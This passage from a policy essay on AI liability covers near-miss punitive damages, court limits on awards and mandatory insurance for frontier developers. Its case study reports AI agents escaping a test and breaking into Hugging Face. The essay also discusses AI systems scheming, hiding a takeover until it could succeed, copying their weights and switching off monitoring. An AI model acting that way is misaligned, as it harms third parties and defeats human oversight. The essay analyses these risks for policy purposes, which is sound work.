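If near-misses are as rare as the catastrophe, the developer saves only $100 million by taking the precaution, so it again refuses. The uncollectable loss is nine times what the developer owns, so the developer has the full incentive to take the precaution only when near-misses are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe.

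A richer developer can pay a larger award. If a $2 trillion company has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, costing $16 trillion, it could not pay the $14 trillion of damages above its value, so an expected $14 billion a year would go uncollected. If it has a near-miss about once a century, the award would be $1.4 trillion, which the company could pay with most of its value.

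Extinction is harder to charge for. In an example he gave AXRP, Weil supposes a system has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected cost is $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second, even if the jury ignores future generations. A developer with $100 billion could pay the full charge for both risks only if a near-miss was at least 81 per cent likely. A jury that thought the chance of extinction was one in 10 million would cut the extinction charge to $8 billion, and nobody can yet measure such small chances well enough to know which figure is right. Courts also tend to value deaths at less than the $10 million that federal agencies use, mostly because they don't count what the life was worth to the person who lost it, a practice Weil would like to change.

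When awards are this large, the limit on what a company can pay turns random jury errors into a bias toward underpayment, so Weil's point that unbiased errors matter little doesn't hold. Suppose the right award is $90 billion, the developer can pay at most $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $30 billion or $150 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer will pay either $30 billion or $100 billion, an average of $65 billion.

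### Applying the formula to the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 looks like a near-miss. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked another company without anyone telling them to, and the damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay for. Almost none of the inputs to the formula are public.

| Input | What the public knows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CP, Hugging Face's loss | It asked for $100 million of computing power, but not as an estimate of the damage | The cost of investigating and repairing the breach |
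| CT, all expected payable harm | OpenAI notified dozens of third parties about its agents' conduct | Their losses, and how likely such an incident was beforehand |
| N, expected uninsurable harm | About 700 agents took part in the attack | The chance that a similar failure would end in catastrophe |
| EP ÷ EA, relative elasticity | OpenAI blames misaligned strategies, and others blame the setup of the test | Whether the cheapest way to prevent the break-in would also reduce the larger risk |

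Some invented numbers show how much the punitive damages depend on N. Suppose Hugging Face lost $20 million, all the victims together lost $50 million, OpenAI should have expected a 1-in-10 chance of such an incident, and the elasticities are equal. CT is then $5 million, and Hugging Face's loss is four times that. If the test carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, N is $10 million and Hugging Face receives $40 million in punitive damages. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, it receives $4 billion. OpenAI's experts would argue for the first figure and Hugging Face's for the second, and it's hard to see what evidence would settle which is right.

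The jury would also have to decide which act created the risk. Weil usually refers to training or deploying a system, but the model that mainly drove the attack was one OpenAI used only internally, so the relevant act might be starting the test.

The cause of the break-in would matter again here. If somebody had left a setting wrong, the cheapest fix is to correct it, which would do little about agents that scheme. If the agents escaped by scheming, the fix is probably better training or closer monitoring, which might greatly reduce the larger risk. Under the formula as written, the cause would hardly change the award if every victim suffered from the same failure, because each victim's elasticity would equal the average. Under Weil's stricter condition, the cause could determine whether Hugging Face received anything beyond compensation.

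Hugging Face chose not to sue, so no jury will decide any of this. The prospect of a $4 billion award might have led it to sue, and a developer facing one would offer a large sum to settle. A reward that large also gives people a reason to look for injuries, or to provoke an agent into causing one. Weil would allow a legislature to divert part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety, which would reduce the temptation to provoke injuries but also the reward for bringing a good case.

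### A catastrophe with no warning

Near-miss damages do not address a catastrophe that comes without a near-miss first. Weil concedes this in his essay on the limits of liability, where he calls near-misses "warning shots". On AXRP, interviewer Daniel Filan worried in particular about very capable systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system clever enough to take over might wait to try until it could succeed.

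Weil has several replies. The proposal doesn't need many near-misses, only a high probability that a given system will have one before it causes a catastrophe. If the rule works, it may not need any, because the developer will take precautions to avoid the award it expects. A system that wants to take over has a reason not to wait, since its developer may retrain it and change its goals. Even if one system would cause a catastrophe without a near-miss, a slightly different version might have had one, so a developer choosing between versions still has a reason to be careful. In a 2024 Lawfare article, Weil wrote that he saw no strong reason to think near-misses would be unlikely, but he told Filan that he really didn't know.

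The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for his view, because agents with a dangerous tendency revealed it early, in a way that did limited damage. But we can't infer much from it about a model that understands it would lose by revealing such a tendency.

Misuse is less likely to produce a suitable near-miss. If police arrest a man before he releases a virus that a chatbot helped him make, he has injured nobody, so there is no plaintiff. If he releases it, the harm may be too large to pay for. There could be cases in between, such as an attack that infects a dozen people, but probably not many.

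Near-miss damages are therefore not fully cause-neutral. Suppose the developer in the example runs two risks, each with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. Runaway agents cause a near-miss once a century on average, and bioterrorism only once in 1,000 years. The developer would expect to pay $1 billion a year for the agents, which is all of the expected harm, but only $200 million, or a fifth, for bioterrorism. It would so spend too little on preventing bioterrorism, although a plaintiff could recover for either kind of near-miss. Weil accepts that other policies would be needed for risks that give no warning.

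### Preventing the warning and not the catastrophe

A developer can also reduce its bill by preventing near-misses while leaving the catastrophe as likely as before. For example, a $50 million filter might stop half of the clumsy break-ins that victims notice but do nothing about an agent capable of a disaster. If the award stays at $90 billion, the filter saves the developer $450 million a year, or $400 million after its cost, compared with $200 million for the precaution that makes people safer.

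Weil's formula partly corrects for this. The filter halves CT but leaves N unchanged, so the same N is spread over half as much payable harm and each award doubles. Weil says that such measures would not reduce a developer's expected punitive damages unless they eliminated payable harm, which is right for a company that can pay any award. In the example, the award would rise to $180 billion but the developer would pay only $100 billion, so the filter would still leave it $350 million ahead. The filter also reduces the developer's incentive to take the real precaution, which now saves it $300 million a year and costs $300 million.

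Weil acknowledges the problem and calls it a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. He responds by putting heavy weight on the elasticity. If the cheapest way to prevent a break-in is a filter that does nothing to prevent disasters, the elasticity for break-ins is close to zero, so they should attract little or no punitive damages. This removes the developer's extra incentive to buy the filter, but gives it no extra reason to prevent the disaster.

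The formula works well if the same flaw causes both clumsy break-ins and disasters, and fixing that flaw is the cheapest way to stop either. How often this is true of AI systems is an empirical question. Safety researchers could measure it by checking whether the cheap measures that reduce small failures in tests also reduce serious ones.

### Hiding the near-miss

In the example, a near-miss costs the developer $90 billion if a victim wins in court and very little if nobody finds out. Paying the victims $1 billion to keep quiet would save the developer $89 billion. OpenAI publicly reported within weeks that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A company that expected a $4 billion award would be much more reluctant to publish such a report.

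Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for risks applies here too. Evidence that a company knew of a danger can already expose it to punitive damages. Makers of many other dangerous products are also tempted to avoid testing, but regulators often push them to test, and he thinks AI developers face no comparable regulation. Strict liability would remove only part of the temptation, because evidence of bad conduct would still tend to increase damages.

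Near-miss damages could further discourage developers from investigating their own risks. N depends on the risk that the developer knew or should have known about, so an internal memo estimating a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. The "should have known" standard helps somewhat, since a company can't reduce N to zero by refusing to investigate. But without such a memo, a plaintiff would have to prove what the missing tests would have found.

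A legal duty to report serious incidents, with heavy penalties for executives who conceal them, seems a more promising response to hidden near-misses than higher damages. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, if companies hide half of their near-misses, courts should double the awards for the rest. In the example this would again require $180 billion from a company with $100 billion, and it would double what the company gains by hiding the next one. Ramakrishnan goes further than a reporting duty and wants the government, or credibly neutral experts, to check that developers are investigating their risks properly. Near-miss damages probably need a reporting duty or checks like these to work at all, because nobody can sue over an incident that stays secret.

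### An award that ruins an unlucky company

Suppose the developer buys the $300 million precaution and takes every other reasonable precaution, but still has a 1-in-200 chance of a near-miss each year. Some of its agents then break into another company and do $10 million of damage. Many people would find it outrageous if a jury ordered the developer to pay $90 billion while a careless rival that happened to have no accident paid nothing.

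Weil answers that the developer pays for the risk it chose to run, not for moral wrongdoing. The careful company pays half as much on average because it has half as many near-misses. Calandrillo (2012) similarly argues that punitive damages are justified without egregious conduct when a defendant has escaped liability before, even by luck. He also warns that enormous awards for morally offensive behaviour can deter companies too much and raise prices. On this view, "punitive" is misleading because near-miss damages are closer to a very irregular insurance premium.

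That may be good economics, but such irregular charges are a problem. A company can plan for $450 million a year, but not for a 1-in-200 chance of losing nine-tenths of its assets. Insurance would normally spread this risk, but the private market can cover only about $20 billion. The award would also leave the developer with only $10 billion to lose, and so with much less reason to be careful, just after its systems had been shown to be dangerous. Weil assumes that the company would withdraw a system that had failed in this way. If near-misses are common, each award is smaller and these problems mostly disappear, so the proposal works best where accidents are frequent and mild.

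Another answer is to charge only developers that were careless. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for very large harms, partly because a company's lawyers can then tell its managers that good safety practices will protect it from ruin. In his example, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and must choose among three safety programmes. The table adds a near-miss award of $5 billion, the most the developer can pay, and assumes near-misses are 20 times as likely as the catastrophe.

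| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Total cost with near-miss awards added | Total cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $1,060m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $575m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $305m | $400m |

Under strict liability alone, the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for the public. Ordinary negligence liability might not change this. Even if the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would prefer the basic one and the risk of ruin, at $60 million, to paying $200 million to be safe from lawsuits. Near-miss awards change the developer's choice, even though it could never pay the full amount that the formula requires.

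A legislature could limit near-miss awards to developers that had failed to take reasonable care. The developer would choose the comprehensive programme for $200 million and owe nothing if a near-miss still occurred. This is fairer, and developers would still have an incentive to take any precaution that a court can identify. But the developer would no longer have to pay for the remaining 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it would have little reason to try to invent a fourth programme or to ask whether it should be running the system at all.

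## Whether courts could award near-miss punitive damages

American law does not allow punitive damages for mere carelessness, so it would not now allow even a near-miss award limited to careless developers. The Restatement (Second) of Torts reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, meaning an evil motive or reckless indifference to other people's rights. Weil told AXRP that recklessness is roughly conduct that even a normal unreasonable person would avoid. In California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. To win punitive damages from a company, the plaintiff must usually also tie that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent.

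Some developers might meet this standard. Ramakrishnan writes that a developer would invite a punitive award if it defended its release of a dangerous model by arguing that it couldn't reduce the risk. But Weil's proposal also has to cover a developer that took every known precaution and accepted the remaining risk, and few judges would call that reckless.

Many state legislatures have also capped punitive damages, according to the Institute for Legal Reform (2023), an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. Florida usually allows the greater of $500,000 or three times the compensatory damages. Virginia allows at most $350,000, however large the harm. In the example that called for a $90 billion award, the near-miss did $10 million of damage, so these caps would limit punitive damages to $30 million in Florida and $350,000 in Virginia. Nebraska allows no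 punitive damages. California has no general cap, but it does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there could not use insurance to spread the cost of an unlucky year.

### Five Supreme Court cases

The federal Constitution also limits punitive damages, and states cannot waive those limits. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process of law, and since the 1990s the Supreme Court has used that clause to review the size of punitive awards.

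**TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993)** helps Weil most. TXO, an oil and gas company, used a bogus claim to some drilling rights to press Alliance into accepting lower royalties. Alliance lost only the $19,000 it spent defending its title, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages, and the Court upheld the award. The main opinion, which only three justices joined in full, compared the $10 million with the $1 million or more that Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. It also borrowed a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award punitive damages far above $10. The example is very close to a near-miss, except that the gunman's recklessness is obvious.

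*BMW v. Gore* (1996) concerned a new car that BMW had repainted without telling the buyer. His loss was $4,000, and the Alabama courts approved $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck the award down because a company must have fair notice of how severe a punishment might be. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. The Court accepted that a higher ratio might be justified when an injury is hard to detect, which is Polinsky and Shavell's reason for punitive damages. Hubbard's *Substantive Due Process Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* argues that the Court's approach lacks clarity and consistency and produces ad hoc decisions.

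**State Farm v. Campbell (2003)** is much less favorable to near-miss punitive damages. State Farm refused to settle a claim against its customer Campbell, leaving him exposed to a judgment larger than his policy limit. Utah's highest court reinstated $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages will satisfy due process. Utah's court had defended the figure partly on the ground that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Polinsky and Shavell would multiply damages for that reason, but the Supreme Court thought the argument had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

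**Philip Morris v. Williams (2007)** arose from the death of an Oregon smoker, whose widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. By five votes to four, the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. A company can't raise defences against people who aren't there, and the jury can only guess how many they are and how badly they were hurt. Jurors may still consider harm to others when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was. The opinion also made clear that the potential harm that counts is potential harm to the plaintiff. (Oregon's courts later upheld the same award on state-law grounds, so the widow kept a judgment nearly 100 times her compensation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples but that some precedents support them.)

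In **Exxon Shipping v. Baker (2008)**, which arose from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Supreme Court cut the punitive damages from $2.5 billion to about $507 million, the same as the compensatory damages. The Court's main concern was that punitive awards are too unpredictable. It relied on judge-made maritime law, not the Constitution, so the decision doesn't bind state courts and Congress could change the rule.

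### What a statute could cure

The $90 billion award is 9,000 times the actual damage of $10 million. A court that applied State Farm strictly would allow at most nine times the damage, or $90 million. The developer has a near-miss about once a century, so it would expect to pay $900,000 a year in punitive damages, while the uncollectable harm averages $900 million a year. The $300 million precaution would save the developer about $50.5 million, nearly all of it by reducing its own expected losses in a catastrophe, so it would again refuse to buy the precaution.

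| Objection to the award | Could a statute cure it? |
|---|---|
| The developer was not malicious or reckless | Yes |
| State law caps the award | Yes |
| The developer had no fair notice | Probably |
| The amount is unpredictable | Yes, if the statute contains a usable formula |
| Much of the risk fell on people in other states | Perhaps, if Congress passes it |
| The ratio to actual harm is too high | Doubtful |
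| The award punishes harm to strangers | Probably not |

Weil thinks a statute that announced the rule in advance would serve much of the Court's purpose in requiring notice. A state could also set a large civil penalty for creating the same risk, which would make punitive damages look less excessive in the comparison with civil penalties that BMW v. Gore requires.

The objection about strangers is the hardest to overcome. A plaintiff could cite TXO to argue that $90 billion is modest beside a potential harm of $1 trillion, but Philip Morris limits the comparison to what the plaintiff might have lost. Suppose the agents broke into a company worth $10 billion, which the catastrophe would have destroyed. Nine times $10 billion is $90 billion, so the award would just fit within a nine-to-one ratio. But a judge would probably discount the $10 billion for the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing it, which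 leaves $10 million. Adding the $10 million of actual damage and multiplying by nine gives a maximum award of $180 million.

The people at risk can't solve this by all joining the suit. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot award damages for a risk that never materialised, unless the risk itself caused some other injury. State courts can set their own rules on who may sue, but most tort claims still require an injury.

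### A change to all of tort law

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the proposal would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil largely agrees, writing in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could apply strict liability to AI alone, by classifying it as abnormally dangerous, but have no similar way to drop the malice requirement for AI alone.

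He told AXRP that the effects in other fields might be minor, since regulation already displaces most tort suits in those with catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power. That seems too optimistic, because his argument applies wherever compensation deters too little. Most patients injured by careless doctors never sue. If one in ten did, a hospital that lost a case would, under his argument, owe ten times the patient's loss, even though no catastrophe was involved. That may make economic sense, but a judge ruling on one AI accident would be reluctant to remake medical malpractice law.

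A legislature can write a rule that applies only to AI and announce it before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route, but he doesn't think it is likely soon. He told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue and that many of the state legislators he talks to are afraid to oppose the technology companies. He hopes there will come a time when politicians are considering bans or pauses, and that making developers pay for harm will then look moderate.

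### Which small harms count as warnings

Trout also doubts that courts could identify small harms correlated with the uninsurable risk. An agent that books the wrong flights and an agent that breaks into a company's servers might each do $50,000 of damage, and the court would have to decide which incident indicates a greater uninsurable risk.

Weil suggested on AXRP that experts could run tests after an accident to see whether it might have gone much worse. They might rerun the same model on the same task 1,000 times in a sealed copy of the system and count how often it goes further, perhaps by copying its own weights or switching off the monitoring. This would be better evidence than opinion, but weak for rare events. If nothing worse happens in 1,000 runs, statisticians can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. For a $1 trillion catastrophe,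 the expected loss could still be up to about $3 billion. The model might also behave better if it recognised the test, and the plaintiff would need the developer's model and logs to run it.

A legislature could define which incidents count as near misses. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House, 2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model. If a near-miss statute borrowed such a definition, the jury would decide only whether the incident met it. But, as with the Hawley–Murphy hacking bill, developers would have less reason to guard against dangers not on the list.

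### Estimates that vary from jury to jury

Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely and to miss much of the available information. Weil accepts that each side would bring its own expert and that jurors would have to choose between them, but he points out that juries already put a price on pain and suffering. Unlike pain, though, an AI catastrophe is something nobody has experienced.

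A judge may exclude the experts' testimony. Under Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), a federal judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable, and may consider whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. Nobody can state the error rate of a method for predicting a kind of disaster that has never happened. Model evaluations would meet this standard more easily, but only on the narrower question of what a model can do. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, which would give jurors at least one estimate from someone neither side hired.

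Weil's argument that liability demands less knowledge than regulation is only partly right. A regulator deciding whether to require the $300 million precaution needs to know that it halves the risk, which a jury doesn't. But the regulator doesn't need to know the exact size of the risk, only whether the yearly chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe is above about 1 in 1,700, the level at which the precaution becomes worth buying. The jury needs a more exact figure, because its award should be ten times larger if the chance is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 1,000.

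Erratic awards also disrupt insurance markets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes a panic in the insurance market in the 1980s to uncertainty about liability. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with day-care providers and towns, could not afford insurance or could not get it at all.

A statutory formula would reduce the variation in awards. A legislature could fix the award for each type of incident, perhaps increasing it with the computing power used to train the model, and leave the jury to decide only what happened. The amounts would be wrong for almost every developer, but a careful developer would still pay less over time because it would have fewer incidents. Developers could also look up the amounts before releasing a model. Weil is open to such a formula, but he told AXRP that he didn't think anyone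 had a good enough one yet.

### Buying lawyers instead of safety

Trout's last criticism is that punitive damages for correlated risks send developers an "oblique and noisy signal", so developers may find it less risky to invest in lawyers than in safety. Suppose the developer in the example can pay $40 million a year for a legal team that halves the chance that a near-miss award survives in court.

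| Developer's expected yearly cost | Neither | Precaution only | Lawyers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own loss in a catastrophe | $100m | $50m | $100m | $50m |
| Near-miss awards | $900m | $450m | $450m | $225m |
| Precaution | $0 | $300m | $0 | $300m |
| Lawyers | $0 | $0 | $40m | $40m |
| Total | $1,000m | $800m | $590m | $615m |

The developer hires the lawyers and skips the precaution. As with hidden near-misses, doubling the award would not help, because the developer could not pay $180 billion.

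Every kind of liability gives companies a reason to hire lawyers. Trout's criticism is stronger here only because the award is so large and its legal basis so shaky. A clear statute would leave less to argue about. If it covered only careless developers, a developer's best defence would be a record of good testing, so its lawyers would press for tests.

Delay also weakens the signal. The Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court set the punitive damages in 2008. A developer that expects to replace a model within a year might reasonably wonder whether its current leaders will still be running the company when it has to pay.

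### A public plaintiff or a special tribunal

A state attorney general could avoid some of these problems by suing for a civil penalty payable to the state. The attorney general represents the public, so most of the people at risk would no longer be strangers to the case. The state could sue even if the victim chose not to, as Hugging Face did. A judge could also set the amount and give reasons. In Tull v. United States (1987), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing federal civil penalties has a right to a jury on liability, but not on the size of the penalty.

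Some members of Congress and campaigners already support this kind of enforcement. Leake & Andersson list civil penalties among the remedies that federal and state attorneys general could seek under the AI LEAD Act. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would give attorneys general a similar power, but only after a catastrophe.

A penalty payable to the state has to satisfy the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man who had failed to report that he was taking it out of the country, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportional to the gravity of his offence. Running a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is grave, and its expected cost is $1 billion a year, so a penalty of about that size might well survive. A $90 billion penalty would be harder to defend, because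 it is that large only to make up for the years without a near-miss. A state could avoid that problem by charging about $900 million every year, but that would be a fee or a tax, which it could collect without waiting for an accident.

A specialist tribunal could make the estimates more consistent. After the insurance crisis of the 1980s, Congress created one for vaccine injuries, which hears the medical evidence and awards compensation funded by a tax on vaccines. But that tribunal cannot award punitive damages, and a federal tribunal that imposed near-miss penalties would also run into the right to a jury trial. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the securities regulator could not impose penalties for fraud without offering a jury trial, largely because the claim resembled an old common-law one. A claim for near-miss damages is even closer to a common-law tort claim.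 It would be safer to have an expert panel estimate the risk and report to the judge or jury in an ordinary court.

### Settlement, and who keeps the money

Private suits would probably end in settlement. The 2025 paper on private governance observes that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so very few produce findings of fact or precedents. Deterrence doesn't require a trial. If the developer thinks a $90 billion award has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, it should be willing to pay up to $4.5 billion to settle, and that prospect gives it some reason to be careful. But the public would learn nothing about the accident, and the next jury would have no earlier estimate to start from. Attorneys general usually have to explain their settlements to the public, and they can bargain for changes in how a company works.

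The developer's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on who receives the money. Several states already take a share of punitive damages, as Weil proposes to do for an AI safety fund. Indiana takes 75 per cent, so a victim who won $90 billion there would keep $22.5 billion. The victim and the developer could both do better by settling for $30 billion, which would save the developer $60 billion and leave the fund with nothing. A rule that diverts damages to a fund therefore has to cover settlements too, and it has to leave the victim a large enough share to make a small company willing to sue OpenAI. A fixed reward, such as ten times the victim's loss, might be enough without making it worthwhile to provoke an accident.

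No court appears to have adopted near-miss punitive damages. Weil wrote that there was no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealised risks, and the idea was still a proposal when he spoke about it in February 2026. The institute's summary of the ARCH Act does not mention punitive damages, and the AI LEAD Act's civil penalties are not tied to the risk of a larger disaster. Weil would still like plaintiffs to ask for near-miss damages, partly because a win in a single state would be valuable, and partly because a refusal would give supporters a reason to go to the legislature.

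## Mandatory insurance

A court can award near-miss damages only after an accident, and only if a victim sues and wins, whereas an insurer charges a premium every year. If the law required frontier developers to insure against the harm they might do to others, they would start paying for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. To set the premium, insurers would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

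Drivers, building contractors and nuclear plant operators already have to show that they can pay for harm from their activities. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to place a similar duty on AI companies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### What the duty adds to liability

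Suppose a small developer has $300 million in assets, and its model has a 1-in-500 chance each year of doing $5 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $300 million, so its expected loss is $600,000 a year. A $2 million precaution that halves the chance would reduce the expected damage by $5 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $300,000, so the developer skips it.

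Suppose the law requires the developer to buy $4.7 billion of cover, which pays out once its own money is gone. The insurer expects to pay $9.4 million a year, and the precaution cuts that to $4.7 million. If the insurer lowers the premium to match, the developer saves $5 million a year in all, as much as the public does, and takes the precaution. If the accident happens anyway, the victims can collect the full $5 billion.

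This works only if the insurer notices the precaution. An insurer that charged $9.4 million either way would still pay the victims, but the precaution would again save the developer only $300,000. The insurer therefore has to inspect the company, and it has a reason to because it could lose $4.7 billion. It can study the developer's safety tests, demand changes before it renews the policy, and refuse to cover a model it considers too dangerous.

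Texas required its oil and gas producers to carry insurance, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites as evidence that mandates can work, found that small producers then did less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

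Insurance does much less for the larger developer in the earlier example. That developer has $100 billion, and each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. It refuses a $300 million precaution that would halve that chance. The table shows how much the precaution would save the developer each year with different amounts of cover, if the premium equals the insurer's expected payout.

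| Cover | Saving on its own losses | Saving on the premium | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $0 | $50m |
| $300 million | $50m | $0.15m | about $50m |
| $20 billion | $50m | $10m | $60m |
| $500 billion | $50m | $250m | $300m |

OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to CSIS. Even if the developer had $20 billion of cover, about the most that Trout thinks any company could buy, the precaution would save it only a fifth of what the precaution costs. The developer would need $500 billion of cover to break even.

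A company whose owners have $2 trillion at stake would take the precaution anyway. Mandatory insurance can make such a company more careful only if the insurer sees risks that the company overlooks, or takes risks more seriously than the company does.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful. Suppose the $100 billion developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $10 billion accident, and could halve that chance for $40 million. Without insurance, the precaution reduces its expected losses by $50 million, so the developer takes it. If a policy pays from the first dollar and the insurer can't tell whether the developer took the precaution, the developer saves nothing by taking it and drops it. If the policy pays only after the developer has spent its own $100 billion, the developer still bears the whole $10 billion loss and takes the precaution.

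Trout reports that Weil prefers cover that starts only at that point. But the insurer would then rarely handle a claim, so it would learn little from accidents. A policy with a large deductible, perhaps several billion dollars, would involve the insurer sooner and still leave the developer with a lot to lose.

### Insurers or auditors

Weil has proposed that the minimum cover should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company whose model could guide someone through making a pathogen would need far more cover than one whose model could not. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a system of private regulation based on mandatory insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay their claims, and the insurers would judge how safe each developer is.

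His claim that the government could do its part without expertise in AI isn't quite right if the minimum depends on what a model can do, because somebody has to measure that. But testing whether a model can write a working computer virus is easier than judging whether its developer has done enough to prevent misuse, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for dangerous capabilities.

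Weil proposes insurers as an alternative to the auditors in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026. The Act would require the largest frontier developers to hire government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to examine the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. CSIS reports that an earlier discussion draft called for an audit every six months at companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

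Developers would typically choose and pay these auditors, which Weil expects would make the auditors lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch agencies if they expected a poor rating. The government could withdraw the licences of auditors who are too lenient, but it would need technical expertise to identify them. The reason for using private auditors was that the government lacked that expertise.

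Underwriters Laboratories is the usual counterexample to the worry that testers go easy on the companies that pay them. Manufacturers pay it to test their electrical goods, and it has a good reputation. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they lost money when faulty wiring caused fires. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they want the tests to be honest. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never bought anything from the developer, so its customers have less reason to demand honest tests.

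CSIS replies that the rating agencies had no supervisor, whereas these auditors would need a licence. Connecticut's new law and a pending Ohio bill also bar the auditors' staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they check. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors, paid for the CSIS report.) This doesn't fully answer Weil, since an auditor who owns no shares still wants next year's fee. CSIS's stronger argument is that an insurer could rely on an auditor's report and still have its own money at stake. Weil also says that insurers could contract the evaluation out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should hire the auditor, and Congress could settle that by having the insurer choose.

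Developers would choose and pay their insurers too. A lenient insurer loses money when claims arrive, but those may take a very long time to come. In the example, the $20 billion policy pays out once in a thousand years on average. An insurer that charged half the right premium would lose about $10 million a year on average and probably never discover the mistake. Trout notes that some scholars suspect underwriters of underpricing slow-developing risks so that their successors face the losses.

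Weil concedes that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. His case against auditors is strongest for accidents that happen every few years, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems.

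He adds that the precautions against such accidents are largely the same ones that reduce the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in involved weakened safeguards and agents escaping a test environment, and a disaster might involve the same failures. If he is right, an insurer that demands better containment to avoid small claims also makes large ones less likely. But a rich developer already pays for its small accidents, with or without insurance, so the insurer helps only if it knows better than the developer how to prevent them.

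### When insurers make an industry safer

In a December 2025 article, Trout asks when insurance reduces harm on balance. He starts from the gap between the care a company takes and the care it should take. Moral hazard tends to widen this gap, and the insurer's inspections, conditions, discounts and safety research narrow it. If the company already takes the right amount of care, insurance cannot improve it.

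Trout thinks frontier developers leave much undone to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. They are racing each other, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals. Many of the companies are young, and their founders tend to be optimists. An insurer is not in the race, and regulators make it hold reserves against bad years. Trout sees much less for insurers to do about harm to a developer's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

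Insurers also vary in how much effort they make. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones. An insurer with little competition has more reason to pay for safety research, because rivals can't use the results to undercut it. Clear, strict liability also helps, because insurers have less to gain from hiring lawyers.

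Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer that nobody find better precautions. Courts judge a defendant largely by what similar companies do, so one developer's improvement could make the others look careless and leave their insurer to pay the claims.

Some of the best evidence that insurance can prevent harm comes from petrol stations. Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks through a public fund, then left owners to buy private insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that leaks became more than 20 per cent less frequent after the change, because insurers charged more for old, leak-prone tanks and owners replaced them.

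American Nuclear Insurers, which insures nuclear plants against liability, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium based on what it finds. A study of American drivers found that those who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30 per cent safer once monitored.

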